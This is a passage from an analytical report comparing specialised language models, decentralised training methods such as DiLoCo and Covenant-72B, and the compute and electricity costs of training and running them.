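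A specialist trained from a borrowed seed is much like the adapted models in the earlier sections and depends just as much on whoever trained the base. The dependence is stronger in one respect, because members can't switch to a better base one at a time. Morrison and colleagues found that their method requires retraining every expert when the base changes. A consortium of 20 hospitals would have to agree on the new base, and all 20 would have to retrain before any of them could use it in the combined model.

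### When a question crosses domains

Seto and colleagues' system uses the opening of a question to choose one specialist, which then answers the whole question. Whether a surgeon's mistake justifies a lawsuit, for example, is a question that needs both medicine and law. If the system chooses the legal specialist, that specialist's medical knowledge comes mostly from the seed.

Recognising the subject seems to be the easier part. The first 32 tokens were enough to pick the right document out of 10,000 in 88% of cases, and choosing among 16 clusters should be easier. Seto and colleagues tested how much the choice of specialist matters by keeping only two of the 16. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 59.6% with 120 billion tokens of shared pretraining, and from 56.9% to 53.9% with only 10 billion. Longer shared pretraining makes a wrong or missing specialist less damaging. But the test questions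 were ordinary ones, so the results are weak evidence about questions that need two fields.

Poor routing can greatly lower a system's scores when the specialists are narrow. Shi and colleagues had a Llama model read each question and choose one specialist to answer it. The system scored only 21.5% on maths, although its maths specialist scored 50.4% alone, so the Llama model must have sent many maths questions to other specialists.

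Other systems mix several specialists' predictions:

p(next token) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_K p_K

Each w is a specialist's weight, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose the legal specialist has a weight of 0.7 and gives the word "negligent" a 60% chance, while the medical specialist has a weight of 0.3 and gives it 20%. The combined chance is 48%. Li and colleagues scaled up to 64 specialists and tested them on types of text that none had trained on. For legal contracts, the system gave a weight of 0.30 to the specialist in general web text, 0.21 to the one in case law and 0.14 to the one in Supreme Court opinions. Using the best eight specialists worked almost as well as using all 64. Gururangan and colleagues needed only two to four specialists.

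Averaging combines the specialists' predictions, but the legal specialist still computes its prediction without information from the medical one. FlexOlmo mixes experts at every layer of the network, which may help with this. Its combined model beat the public model and every individual expert on a group of common-sense and science tests, even though each expert alone did worse than the public model.

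This closer mixing makes it harder to spread the finished system across many owners. If each question goes to one specialist, a hospital and a law firm can each run their own model, and only the small router has to cover both. A FlexOlmo model may use different experts for every token and layer, so in practice they all have to be in the same data centre. The full FlexOlmo model uses 20 billion parameters per token, nearly three times as many as the public model it started from. Morrison and colleagues' model needs at least four of its five experts active. With three, its maths score fell from 56.2 to 19.5.

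## Spreading one training run over the internet

Specialist models that train separately don't need fast connections because they exchange very little data. Training one shared model is harder because all the participants have to keep their copies synchronised.

### Why ordinary training needs fast links

In the usual method, data parallelism, each machine holds a full copy of the model. At every step, each machine takes different text and works out a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that gives the direction and size of the change to make. The machines average their gradients and all make the same change, so the copies stay identical. Each machine therefore has to send and receive a list as long as the model itself:

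synchronisation time = 2 × N × bits / bandwidth

N is the number of parameters, "bits" is the number of bits used for each value, and the 2 covers sending and receiving. Epoch AI takes 60 megabits per second as a typical home upload speed, which gives these times for one synchronisation:

| Model | 32 bits per value | 4 bits per value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 18 minutes | 2 minutes |
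| 72 billion parameters | 21 hours | 2.7 hours |

If a developer trains a billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, with a million tokens per step, the machines have to synchronise 200,000 times. If each synchronisation takes 18 minutes, the total is almost seven years, while one eight-H100 server could finish the whole job in four or five days. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, Epoch AI estimates that training this way would take 5,000 years.

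*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) simulates the link speeds that training requires. For a 10-billion-parameter model with steps of 0.8 seconds, ordinary training needs about 105 gigabits per second to keep the chips computing even half the time. That is over 1,700 times the home upload speed.

### DiLoCo: synchronising less often

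Researchers at Google DeepMind published the most widely used remedy in 2023. They called it DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. It works in rounds:

1. All M participants start the round with the same parameters, θ.
2. Each participant takes H ordinary training steps on its own share of the text, without contacting the others. These are the inner steps.
3. Each participant subtracts its new parameters from the starting ones: Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
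4. The participants average these differences to get Δ.
5. They treat Δ as if it were a gradient and use it to update the starting parameters. This is the outer step.
6. Everyone takes the updated parameters and starts the next round.

Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00 and two participants move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The differences are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08, so the simplest outer step would set the parameter to 0.92, the average of the two new values. DiLoCo adds momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds, and this works much better than plain averaging.

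Morrison and colleagues averaged the parameters of fully trained specialists and got a nearly useless model. DiLoCo avoids this because its copies of the model train separately for only a few dozen or a few hundred steps before they all restart from the same parameters.

The participants synchronise once every H inner steps, which cuts traffic by a factor of H. Epoch AI reports that the original experiments used up to 500 inner steps with only a small loss of quality. But DiLoCo alone is not enough for home connections. In the simulation by Charles and colleagues, the 10-billion-parameter model needed 0.5 gigabits per second even with 300 inner steps, about eight times the home upload speed.

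A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the parameters into groups and synchronises one group at a time while training continues. This spreads out the traffic and greatly reduces the time machines spend waiting for data. When it sends values in 4-bit form, it needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary data parallelism, according to Epoch AI.

### Small models lose more from being split up

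Specialised models are often small, which helps in a decentralised run because small models are quicker to synchronise. However, Charles and colleagues found that small models also lose more quality than large ones when many copies train separately. They trained models at 20 tokens per parameter, with 30 inner steps between synchronisations, and compared the final loss with that of ordinary training.

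| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 0.7% worse | 2.0% worse | 3.9% worse |
| 335 million | 0.1% worse | 0.9% worse | 2.0% worse |
| 2.4 billion | 0.1% better | 0.3% worse | 1.1% worse |
| 10 billion | 0.2% better | 0.3% worse | Not tested |

Loss falls slowly as compute rises, so making up even a small difference in loss takes disproportionately more compute. Under the scaling law that Charles and colleagues fitted to ordinary training, making up a 3.9% difference takes about 2.2 times as much compute, and making up 1.1% takes about 1.3 times as much. With eight copies, the smallest model therefore wastes more than half of its compute, and the 2.4-billion-parameter model wastes about a fifth. But the larger model takes 43 minutes to synchronise at 60 megabits per second and 32 bits per value, compared with 37 seconds for the smallest.

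Hardly anyone has to make this choice, because a model small enough to synchronise easily can usually be trained on one server. At 20 tokens per parameter, the eight-H100 server could train the 35-million-parameter model in under a minute and the 2.4-billion-parameter model in less than three days.

Some of DiLoCo's good results come from its outer step, which improves training even when there is only one copy of the model and so nothing to synchronise. Single-copy DiLoCo beat ordinary training by 0.1% to 0.4%, an improvement that the owner of a data centre can use too. At 2.4 billion parameters, DiLoCo with eight copies was 1.5% worse than with one.

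Very large networks might lose much more. Epoch AI estimates that going from one copy to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a network with 10,000 copies would need six times as much compute as a data centre. No experiment has come close to that number of copies, so the sixfold figure is only a rough estimate.

### Sending less each time

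Participants can also shrink the data they send. Quantisation stores each value in fewer bits, and sparsification sends only some of the values. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) combined both with DiLoCo's infrequent synchronisation to train a 72-billion-parameter model.

Their software divides each participant's update into blocks of 4,096 values and keeps the 64 largest in each block. It uses 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position in the block:

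64 × (2 + 12) / 4,096 ≈ 0.22 bits per parameter

This is 146 times less than 32 bits per parameter, and cuts the update from 288 gigabytes to about 2. The software saves the part it didn't send and adds most of it to the next round's update, so small changes that keep going in the same direction build up until they are sent.

Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent an average of 70 seconds synchronising, so their chips were computing about 94.5% of the time. The figure for INTELLECT-1, an earlier decentralised run that used DiLoCo with 8-bit values, was about 82%, even though its model was a seventh of the size and its participants synchronised less often.

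The reported connection speeds don't quite fit the figure of 70 seconds, however. Lidin and colleagues give limits of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. Each participant downloads the updates of all the others, which with 20 participants is about 37 gigabytes per round and would take ten minutes at 500 megabits per second. The numbers would agree if the speeds were in megabytes per second, but the connections would then be eight times faster and well beyond what most homes have. Each participant's download also grows with the size of the group, so this design suits twenty well-equipped participants better than thousands of small ones.

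### Splitting the model itself

DiLoCo requires every participant to hold the whole model. At 16 bytes per parameter, training a 72-billion-parameter model takes more than a terabyte of memory, and Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to provide at least eight B200 GPUs. At that rate, a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory could train a model of only about 1.5 billion parameters.

Model parallelism avoids this by giving each participant only part of the model. In pipeline parallelism, for example, one machine runs the first few layers and sends its results to another, which runs the next few. Corrections then travel back through the same machines. The machines have to communicate for every passage of text, so this approach seems badly suited to the internet. With layers as wide as Covenant-72B's, sending the results for one 2,048-token passage from one machine to the next takes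 about 4.5 seconds at 60 megabits per second and 16 bits per value.

Larger models and compression both make this more practical. Doubling the width of the layers doubles the data the machines have to send but quadruples the arithmetic, so machines training larger models spend a smaller share of their time communicating. Epoch AI describes a method from Pluralis Research that compresses the results passed between layers up to a hundredfold, which could cut the 4.5 seconds to about 0.05. Pluralis has trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way, and another with 7.5 billion parameters on a network of volunteers.

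Pluralis has also experimented with giving each machine a different part of a long document, and other groups have put the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different machines. All of these methods let smaller machines take part, but each machine depends on the others at every step. If one volunteer turns off a computer, the other machines have to wait or find a replacement.

### Reinforcement learning with scattered machines

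Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out than pretraining because much of the work is generating answers. A machine that generates answers downloads the current model, attempts some tasks and sends back text rather than gradients, which are far larger. A small central group of machines then uses the graded answers to update the model.

Sending out the new parameters takes time, so developers let the scattered machines work with an older version, often two to five updates behind. Prime Intellect used this method, called asynchronous reinforcement learning, for INTELLECT-2, which started from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. Epoch AI reports that more than 800 machines generated answers, using four times as much compute as the training machines. The software discarded any group of answers that all got the same score, since the model can't learn from them, and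 this increased the share of work that the scattered machines could do.

This could suit specialised models well. Reinforcement learning took more than half of the chip-hours in Thomson's final run, and Harvey trained Tenet with reinforcement learning alone. But a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Downloading each new version at 60 megabits per second would take 2.4 hours, and the model wouldn't fit on an ordinary gaming card without heavy compression. The machines also need access to the tasks. A law firm could send synthetic files to strangers' computers, but it could hardly send its clients' documents.

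Prime Intellect itself ran its next and larger reinforcement-learning project, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

### How the finished models compare

Lidin and colleagues tested three decentralised models and three centrally trained ones on the same seven multiple-choice tests. The table gives each model's average score and its score on MMLU, a broad test of school and professional knowledge on which guessing gets about 25%. Compute is calculated as 6ND.

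| Model | Training | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Average (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6×10²² | 57.7 | 32.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | Central | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4×10²² | 61.3 | 41.7 |
| Consilience 40B | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9×10²³ | 49.0 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8×10²³ | 69.6 | 67.1 |
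| K2 | Central | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5×10²³ | 69.3 | 65.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | Central | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4×10²³ | 71.3 | 65.6 |

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on up to 112 H100s in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Prime Intellect trains first distributed LLM across three continents*. The model did somewhat worse than the smaller Llama 2, which was trained with 40% more compute.

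In Nous Research's **Consilience 40B** run, participants synchronise at every step but send very little data, because they send large changes first and save up small ones. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* explains that its network, Psyche, coordinates the participants through a blockchain, a shared public ledger. The version tested had used nearly five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but scored lower on every test, and did no better than guessing on MMLU. These weak results can't be attributed to training over the internet alone, because the data and the training method were also different.

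**Covenant-72B** is much better evidence that decentralised training can work. It matched K2 with slightly less compute and came close to the larger Llama 2. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Covenant's developers could use better-filtered web text than Meta had then. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that differences in data and training recipes make the comparison inexact. After they fine-tuned the model separately from the network, it was better than K2 at following instructions (64.7% against 45.5%) but worse at school mathematics problems (63.9% against 79.0%).

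Covenant-72B was also open to anyone with the right hardware, while the developers of INTELLECT-1 and Consilience approved each participant. Strangers may send faulty updates or copy other people's work to collect the reward, so a validator program tests a sample of updates. It measures how much each one reduces the model's loss on the text assigned to that participant and on other text. If the update reduces loss more on the other text, the participant probably didn't train on the assigned text and gets a negative score.

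About 24 participants submitted updates in an average round, and the system used about 17 of those updates, leaving nearly a third unused. Some of this surplus was deliberate, so that replacements were ready when someone left. Participation was also lower than planned. The developers had to hold the learning rate steady for 13,500 steps in the middle of the run because reaching the token target was going to take longer than expected.

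At least 70 participants took part over the whole run, each with a server far beyond a hobbyist's budget. They exchanged updates through the storage service of one company, Cloudflare. With eight chips each, the average of 17 participants had about 135 chips in total, fewer than half of the 368 that the Thomson team had at its peak.

Projects designed for home computers are much smaller. CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1* has about 658 million parameters, which its makers set to random values before releasing the model in 2026 for volunteers to train together. It would fit on many gaming cards, and at 60 megabits per second each synchronisation would take about 12 minutes at 32 bits per parameter, or a minute and a half at 4 bits. But at 20 training tokens per parameter, the eight-H100 server could train it in under five hours for about $75. The project may teach people a lot about training, but it doesn't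 save the volunteers much money.

IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Patent Proposes Paying Gamers to Let AI Train* (2026) describes a similar idea, a Microsoft patent for training AI on idle gaming PCs and possibly rewarding their owners. A patent is far from a working service. Even if Microsoft built one, the company would presumably decide what to train, so control would stay centralised although many people owned the machines.

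### Google's version for unreliable machines

Some of the best recent research on training over slow and unreliable connections comes from a company with its own data centres. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes DiLoCo's need for all groups of chips to finish a round together. Each group trains at its own pace and sends parts of the model to a central program. The program waits briefly, then merges whatever has arrived, giving more weight to groups that have processed more text. A group that fails can later copy the current model and rejoin.

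The test simulated failures in a cluster of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, so that something broke every 26 seconds. Ordinary training that can drop broken machines did useful work 58% of the time, while the new method with eight groups did so 88% of the time. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens under these conditions averaged 69.8% on tests of language ability with the new method and 69.7% with ordinary training. Without simulated failures, the new method also matched ordinary training in models of up to 9 billion parameters.

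Differences in machine speed were less of a problem than one might expect. The team mixed two generations of Google's chips and varied their speeds further. Waiting for every group to finish left the chips idle 16% of the time and gave an average score of 54.4%. Merging whatever had arrived after a short wait removed the idle time and gave 55.3%. Without the wait, the score fell to 51.4%.

All of this would help volunteers, whose computers differ in speed and go offline without warning. But Google owned all of the machines, so these runs were distributed rather than decentralised, and the method has no protection against dishonest participants. Google can also use the method to take advantage of its own spare capacity. In another test, temporarily raising the number of groups from 4 to 16 when extra chips were available cut training time by 38%, compared with 20% for ordinary training.

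The largest companies have a strong reason to develop such methods. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that these limits are pushing the biggest clusters beyond single data centres.

### How large decentralised runs could become

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. The largest decentralised runs were still about a thousand times smaller than the largest frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up around the middle of 2031.

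Bandwidth probably won't be what limits the size of a training run. Epoch AI calculates that the methods in Covenant-72B would have let INTELLECT-1's developers train a model eight times larger over the same connections, using 64 times as much compute because larger models also need more text. Streaming DiLoCo could quadruple that compute, allowing runs of about 1.5×10²⁵ FLOP.

The harder question is where the chips would come from, and Epoch AI looks at two precedents:

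- **Folding@home**, in which volunteers simulated how proteins move, reached 2.43×10¹⁸ FLOP per second at its peak. At that speed, a hundred-day run would use about 2×10²⁵ FLOP, similar to the original GPT-4.
- **Bitcoin** miners own equipment worth about $30 billion. The same investment in AI chips would pay for a gigawatt-scale site and a run of about 3×10²⁷ FLOP, six times the size of Grok 4's.

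Bitcoin probably overstates how much hardware people would contribute to a training network, because miners buy equipment to earn a direct income from it. A network that trains a free model has to pay people some other way, as Covenant's network did with a blockchain reward. Folding@home is a closer comparison for a volunteer project, but its participants could simulate separate pieces of a problem without constantly synchronising.

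Covenant-72B, published in March 2026, was the largest decentralised pretraining run up to then, according to its developers. It used about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute, so the gap had not closed, and only 1.6 times as much as Consilience. One run is too little to show that growth has slowed, but to stay on the trend of 20-fold growth a year, the largest run at the end of 2026 would need about twelve times as much compute as Covenant-72B. Most of the Claude models of 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is at most about 200 times Covenant-72B's compute. Those models also benefited from better algorithms, so the gap in ability could be larger than the gap in compute.

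Covenant's network also seems to have been slower than Epoch AI's estimate of 9×10¹⁷ FLOP per second, which is about a three-hundredth of a frontier data centre's speed. The batch sizes and times in the Covenant paper imply only about 7×10¹⁶, or less than a four-thousandth. Folding@home's peak speed was about 35 times higher than that.

### Which jobs need a network

Most specialised training jobs are far smaller than any of these runs. The table compares five jobs on the eight-H100 server, a rented cluster of 64 such servers, and a network as fast as Covenant's. The cluster is the same size as the one that trained the FlexOlmo seed. The last job is training Marin, a general model that Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes as having 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. The compute figure for Marin comes from 虎嗅网's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程*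 (2026).

| Job | Compute (FLOP) | One server | Rented cluster | Decentralised network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small legal model from scratch, 420 million parameters | 2.1×10¹⁹ | 2 hours | 2 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Adapting a 14-billion-parameter model to law | 1.1×10²¹ | 4 days | 1.5 hours | 4.5 hours |
| Domain model from scratch, 1 billion parameters | 1.2×10²¹ | 4 to 5 days | 1.7 hours | 5 hours |
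| Protein model (ESMC 6B) | 2.4×10²³ | 2.4 years | 2 weeks | 6 weeks |
| General base (Marin) | 2.7×10²⁴ | Too large for its memory | 5 months | 15 months, if participants could hold or split the model |

The cluster's times assume that its servers lose no efficiency by working together. The network's times leave out the extra compute needed to make up for training many copies separately. Training 17 copies would take about 70% more compute, by Epoch AI's rule.

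The first three jobs don't need a network. Training the small legal model would take less than the 20 minutes that Covenant's participants worked before their first synchronisation. A developer in a hurry can rent 64 servers for a sixty-fourth of the time and pay about the same as for one, if a cloud company will rent them for that short a period. Using a network would mean finding participants, checking their work and sending them the training text to save a few days on a job that costs less than $2,000.

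Adapting a very large model is the main exception among legal jobs. Full training of Thomson's 397-billion-parameter base takes over 6 terabytes of memory, or ten servers, even on very little text. A DiLoCo-style network wouldn't help, because every participant would need those ten servers. The participants would instead have to split the model between them, which nobody has yet done over the internet with a model this large.

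Of the specialised models, the protein model would best suit training over a network. It has 6 billion parameters and fits on one server, so each participant could hold a full copy. Protein sequences are mostly public, so participants could also share the data. Renting the compute would cost about $330,000. A group of universities with 17 idle servers between them might train the model in a couple of months for the price of electricity and staff, although their servers would have to match Covenant's newer chips. If one university has a cluster that is idle for two weeks, it would be much simpler to train the model there.

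Training a general base model takes the most compute, and most small developers now use one that someone else has trained. Even for this kind of training, a central cluster is attractive when a group can get one. Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University, planned to train for about three months on 11 connected systems with 72 chips each, using computing donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jen-Hsun Huang, and his wife Lori.

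Covenant's developers have released their model for anyone to adapt, but a law firm choosing a base model in 2026 can download much stronger ones from Alibaba or Moonshot. A network would matter more if those companies stopped releasing their models. At Covenant's speed, it would need about nine months to match the 1.6×10²⁴ FLOP used to train Qwen2.5's 14-billion-parameter model, or about fifteen months with the extra 70%.

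## Energy use of specialised and dispersed training

By Epoch AI's rule, a network that trains 17 copies of a model needs about 70% more compute than a data centre, and so more electricity. How much electricity a run takes depends on how efficiently the machines turn it into useful arithmetic:

energy = training compute / useful FLOP per joule

A joule is one watt for one second, and a kilowatt-hour (kWh) is 3.6 million joules.

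For an H100, the efficiency follows from the assumptions that Epoch AI used for Grok 4. The chip draws up to 700 watts. Processors, switches and other hardware multiply that by 2.03, and cooling and power conversion multiply it by another 1.2. The average draw during training is about three-quarters of the peak:

700 × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 ≈ 1,280 watts

At 40% of its peak speed, the chip does about 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which works out at 3.1×10¹¹ per joule.

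| Run | Compute (FLOP) | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Small legal model from scratch, 420 million parameters | 2.1×10¹⁹ | 19 kWh |
| Adapting a 14-billion-parameter model to Portuguese law, full run | 5.2×10²¹ | 4.7 MWh |
| Protein model (ESMC 6B) | 2.4×10²³ | 210 MWh |
| Pretraining the base of the Portuguese legal model | 1.6×10²⁴ | 1.4 GWh |
| Grok 4 | 5×10²⁶ | 450 GWh |

An average American household uses about 29 kWh a day (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*), so the legal adaptation would use as much electricity as a household does in about five months. At 8 to 20 cents per kWh, that electricity costs $370 to $930, which is already included in the $7,200 server rental.

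Published figures are close to these estimates. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured the power that chips drew while training Olmo 3, an open model family, and added an allowance for the rest of the data centre. The 32-billion-parameter base model took 1.12 million H100-hours and about 1,515 MWh, or 1,350 watts per chip, which is 6% above the estimate here. *Apertus* (2025) reports 6.74×10²⁴ FLOP and about 5 GWh for the Swiss consortium's 70-billion-parameter model, or 3.7×10¹¹ FLOP per joule. The 5 GWh excludes cooling, and adding 20% for it lowers the efficiency to 3.1×10¹¹ FLOP per joule.

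The estimate fits Grok 4 less well because its chips seem to have run at more than 40% of their peak speed. Epoch AI puts that training run at 310 GWh. The mismatch is small compared with the difference in energy use between adapting a model to law and training a frontier model.

### How many adaptations equal one frontier run

The table shows how many adaptations of each kind would use as much electricity as Grok 4's 310 GWh. The Thomson figure assumes that a B200 draws up to 1,000 watts and has the same overheads as an H100.

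| Adaptation | Electricity | Number that would equal Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese legal model, one full run | 4.7 MWh | 66,000 |
| All 16 runs in the Portuguese experiment | 32 MWh | 9,600 |
| Two SaulLM legal models, whole project | 65 MWh | 4,700 |
| Thomson's large model, final run | 160 MWh | 1,900 |
| Apertus 1.5, continued pretraining | 1.1 GWh | 280 |

*SaulLM-54B & SaulLM-141B* (2024) reports that adapting models with 54 and 141 billion parameters to law used 65,480 kWh, including debugging and fine-tuning. This figure comes from job-by-job tracking.

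Most projects use far more energy than their final run alone. Experiments and failed runs used 82% of Olmo 3's chip-hours, and Morrison and colleagues estimate that the whole project used 12.3 GWh, compared with 1.9 GWh for the final runs. K2, the centrally trained model that Covenant-72B matched, needed an extra 30 days because its loss repeatedly jumped. According to *LLM360 K2* (2025), this added 129 MWh to the 431 MWh for pretraining.

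It is fair to compare only final runs, because frontier developers also run many experiments. But one large developer searches for good settings once, while a thousand small ones may each repeat much the same search. If hospitals shared the results of one search, and their projects split energy between experiments and the final run as Olmo 3 did, each hospital that reused the results could save around four-fifths of its energy.

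Experiments can use up the energy saved by adapting an existing model. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) puts continued pretraining at 1.1 GWh, less than a quarter of the 5 GWh used to pretrain the original model. But the whole project, including experiments, received 9 million chip-hours, equivalent to about 5 GWh. The upgrade therefore took about as much electricity as the original's pretraining, though the figure for the original excludes its experiments.

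Energy use also depends on the kind of adaptation. Turning the larger Olmo 3 base into a model that follows instructions took under 6 MWh after the stages that all versions shared. Turning it into a model that reasons at length took 98 MWh, 17 times as much. Generating attempts for reinforcement learning accounted for 87% of that. Scattered machines can generate these attempts, which means that much of the energy for training a reasoning specialist could be drawn from many places.

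### Power at one site

A run's total energy use determines its electricity bill and most of its emissions. Whether a site can host the run depends on the site's power, the rate at which it can supply electricity. The eight-H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts on average, roughly as much as a home car charger, and the legal adaptation needs that much power for 19 days. Grok 4's 310 GWh, spread over a hundred days, would need about 130 megawatts.

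Many industrial parks in medium-sized cities could supply enough power to train even a national language model. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) estimates that training one in Brazil or Mexico would have a peak demand of 0.41 megawatts using H100s over 150 days, or 1.49 megawatts using older A100s over 90 days.

Dispersing training helps the largest companies more than developers of specialised models, who have little trouble getting enough power. Epoch AI forecasts that the biggest training runs will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030, and Ostrovsky puts the capacity of the largest American power plant at about 7 gigawatts. Requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid can take over 55 months.

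Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be next to a gas plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre would connect them. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. One company would control all the machines, so the run would be distributed rather than decentralised, despite the article's title.

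Synchronising the sites would add at most five days to a hundred-day run. Five days at 10 gigawatts is 1.2 terawatt-hours, almost four times the energy used to train Grok 4, though the true figure would be lower because chips draw less power while they wait. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get enough power, because splitting a run adds engineering work and points of failure.

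### How dispersal raises the total

Volunteers and universities often have older chips, which need more electricity for the same arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year, so chips two years behind use about twice as much energy, and chips three years behind about 2.7 times as much. The Brazilian and Mexican plans give a similar result. Multiplying each peak load by the length of the run gives about 1.5 GWh with H100s and 3.2 GWh with A100s for the same model.

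Chips also use electricity while they wait for data. Hoang, He and Goudarzi (2026), in *GeoTrain*, estimate each chip's energy for a training step as:

energy = idle power × total time + (active power − idle power) × computing time

Suppose a chip draws 700 watts when working and 200 when waiting. An hour of uninterrupted work uses 0.7 kWh. If slow connections stretch the same work over four hours, it uses 1.3 kWh.

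Adding machines can make a run both slower and less efficient. Hoang and colleagues split a model's layers among seven chips of different types in different places, then found that using only the best four cut the time per step by 75%. Their software also chose how many layers each chip held, and its plans used up to 11.7% less energy than those of earlier methods.

Waiting chips draw 25% to 35% of their peak power, according to *PowerScale* (Mehboob, Zink and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's simulations of training at 100 sites, energy use fell by a factor of up to 3.9 when nearby sites combined their updates before sending them further. The simulations used small image classifiers and text predictors, so the size of the saving may differ for large language models. A well-designed network also wastes much less energy to begin with. Covenant-72B's chips waited only about 5.5% of the time,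 which would have added about 2% to their energy use.

These losses multiply. If a group of universities trained the protein model ESMC 6B on 17 scattered servers with chips two years behind the best, the run might need 1.7 times the compute, twice the energy per operation and 2% more energy for waiting. It would use about 740 MWh instead of 210, which would cost $60,000 to $150,000 at the same electricity prices. Renting H100s would cost $330,000, so the universities could save money while using three and a half times as much electricity.

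Reusing old chips instead of making new ones saves little carbon. Morrison and colleagues estimate that manufacturing emits 0.013 kilograms of carbon dioxide per H100-hour, compared with about 0.45 kilograms from the electricity used for Olmo 3. The manufacturing figure is rough, because chipmakers don't publish the data.

*Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) argues the opposite, that training on phones and other small devices would save energy. It puts cooling at 30% to 40% of a data centre's electricity and compares a small Nvidia chip that draws 7.5 watts with a data-centre chip that draws 250. But at its peak of about 1.3×10¹² operations a second, the small chip does roughly an eighth as much arithmetic per joule as an H100 at its peak. Avoiding cooling would also save less energy if the data centre is efficient. Under the assumptions for Grok 4, cooling and power conversion together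 take only a sixth of the total.

### Energy in use

A specialised model may save more electricity in use than in training. *Transforming AI from Generalist Tools to Specialised Teammates* (Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop, 2025) estimates that a specialised model for classifying financial regulations used about 1/200th of the energy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it was more accurate.

Each model received 713 pages of anti-money-laundering rules and had to choose from 164 labels, such as one for the power to freeze assets. The specialist was a fine-tuned version of Mistral 3 Instruct, an open-weight model with 24 billion parameters, running in compressed form on one A100 GPU. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses labels or adds wrong ones.

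| Model | F1 score | Energy for 713 pages | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.58 | 21 Wh | $0.20 |
| Mistral before fine-tuning | 0.31 | 28 Wh | $0.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.42 | 4,456 Wh | $16.00 |

Fine-tuning explains the accuracy, but the energy saving comes from running a smaller model efficiently. Mistral used less than a hundredth of Gemini's estimated energy even before fine-tuning, so a general model of the same size would provide nearly all of the saving.

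Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop estimated Gemini's energy use rather than measuring it. They started with an estimate of 2.5 watt-hours for reading 10,000 tokens, multiplied it by 2.5 to allow for Gemini's extra reasoning and applied the result to all 713 pages. For the specialist, they multiplied the running time by the chip's power and left out the rest of the server. Epoch AI's figures for newer systems imply that other computing hardware adds 74% to the chip's power. With that included, the specialist would use about 1/120th of Gemini's energy.

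The accuracy comparison also favours the specialist. Ashton-Lelliott works for RegGenome, the company that built it, and Wardrop founded RegGenome's parent research project. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Study* (2025) reports that nearly 100 regulators and commercial customers use the company's data. RegGenome also supplied the labels and the test pages. The specialist had learned from examples how the company's analysts apply those labels, while Gemini had only the written definitions. This is a real advantage for a company that wants its own labels applied consistently, but it is weak evidence about legal reasoning or drafting.

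Independent evidence supports using small models for classification. *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference* (2025) tested models on 189 texts and found that their energy use varied more than a millionfold. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 used a seventh as much energy as the 72-billion-parameter version, and its accuracy was 0.07 lower. But the most accurate model was a simple linear one that used ready-made numerical summaries of each text. For a task this narrow, an organisation may not need to train a language model.

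How much a specialist model is used determines whether its energy savings offset the energy used to train it. Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop's figures imply a saving of about 6.2 watt-hours per page. If training a specialist took 4.7 MWh, as the Portuguese legal run did, the savings would offset that after about 750,000 pages. They estimate that processing RegGenome's whole collection with Gemini would cost $540,000, which implies that the collection has about 24 million pages. Processing it once with a specialist instead would save enough electricity for about 30 such training runs.

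A law firm that asks short questions would save much less energy. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses around 0.6 watt-hours to reply to a 100-word message. If a specialist as efficient as RegGenome's replied instead, it would take about 8 million questions to save as much energy as its training used. Fifty lawyers who each asked 100 questions every working day would take more than six years to reach that number, and the base model would be long out of date by then. Agents use much more energy per task, so a specialist that replaced a large model in that work could offset its training energy sooner.

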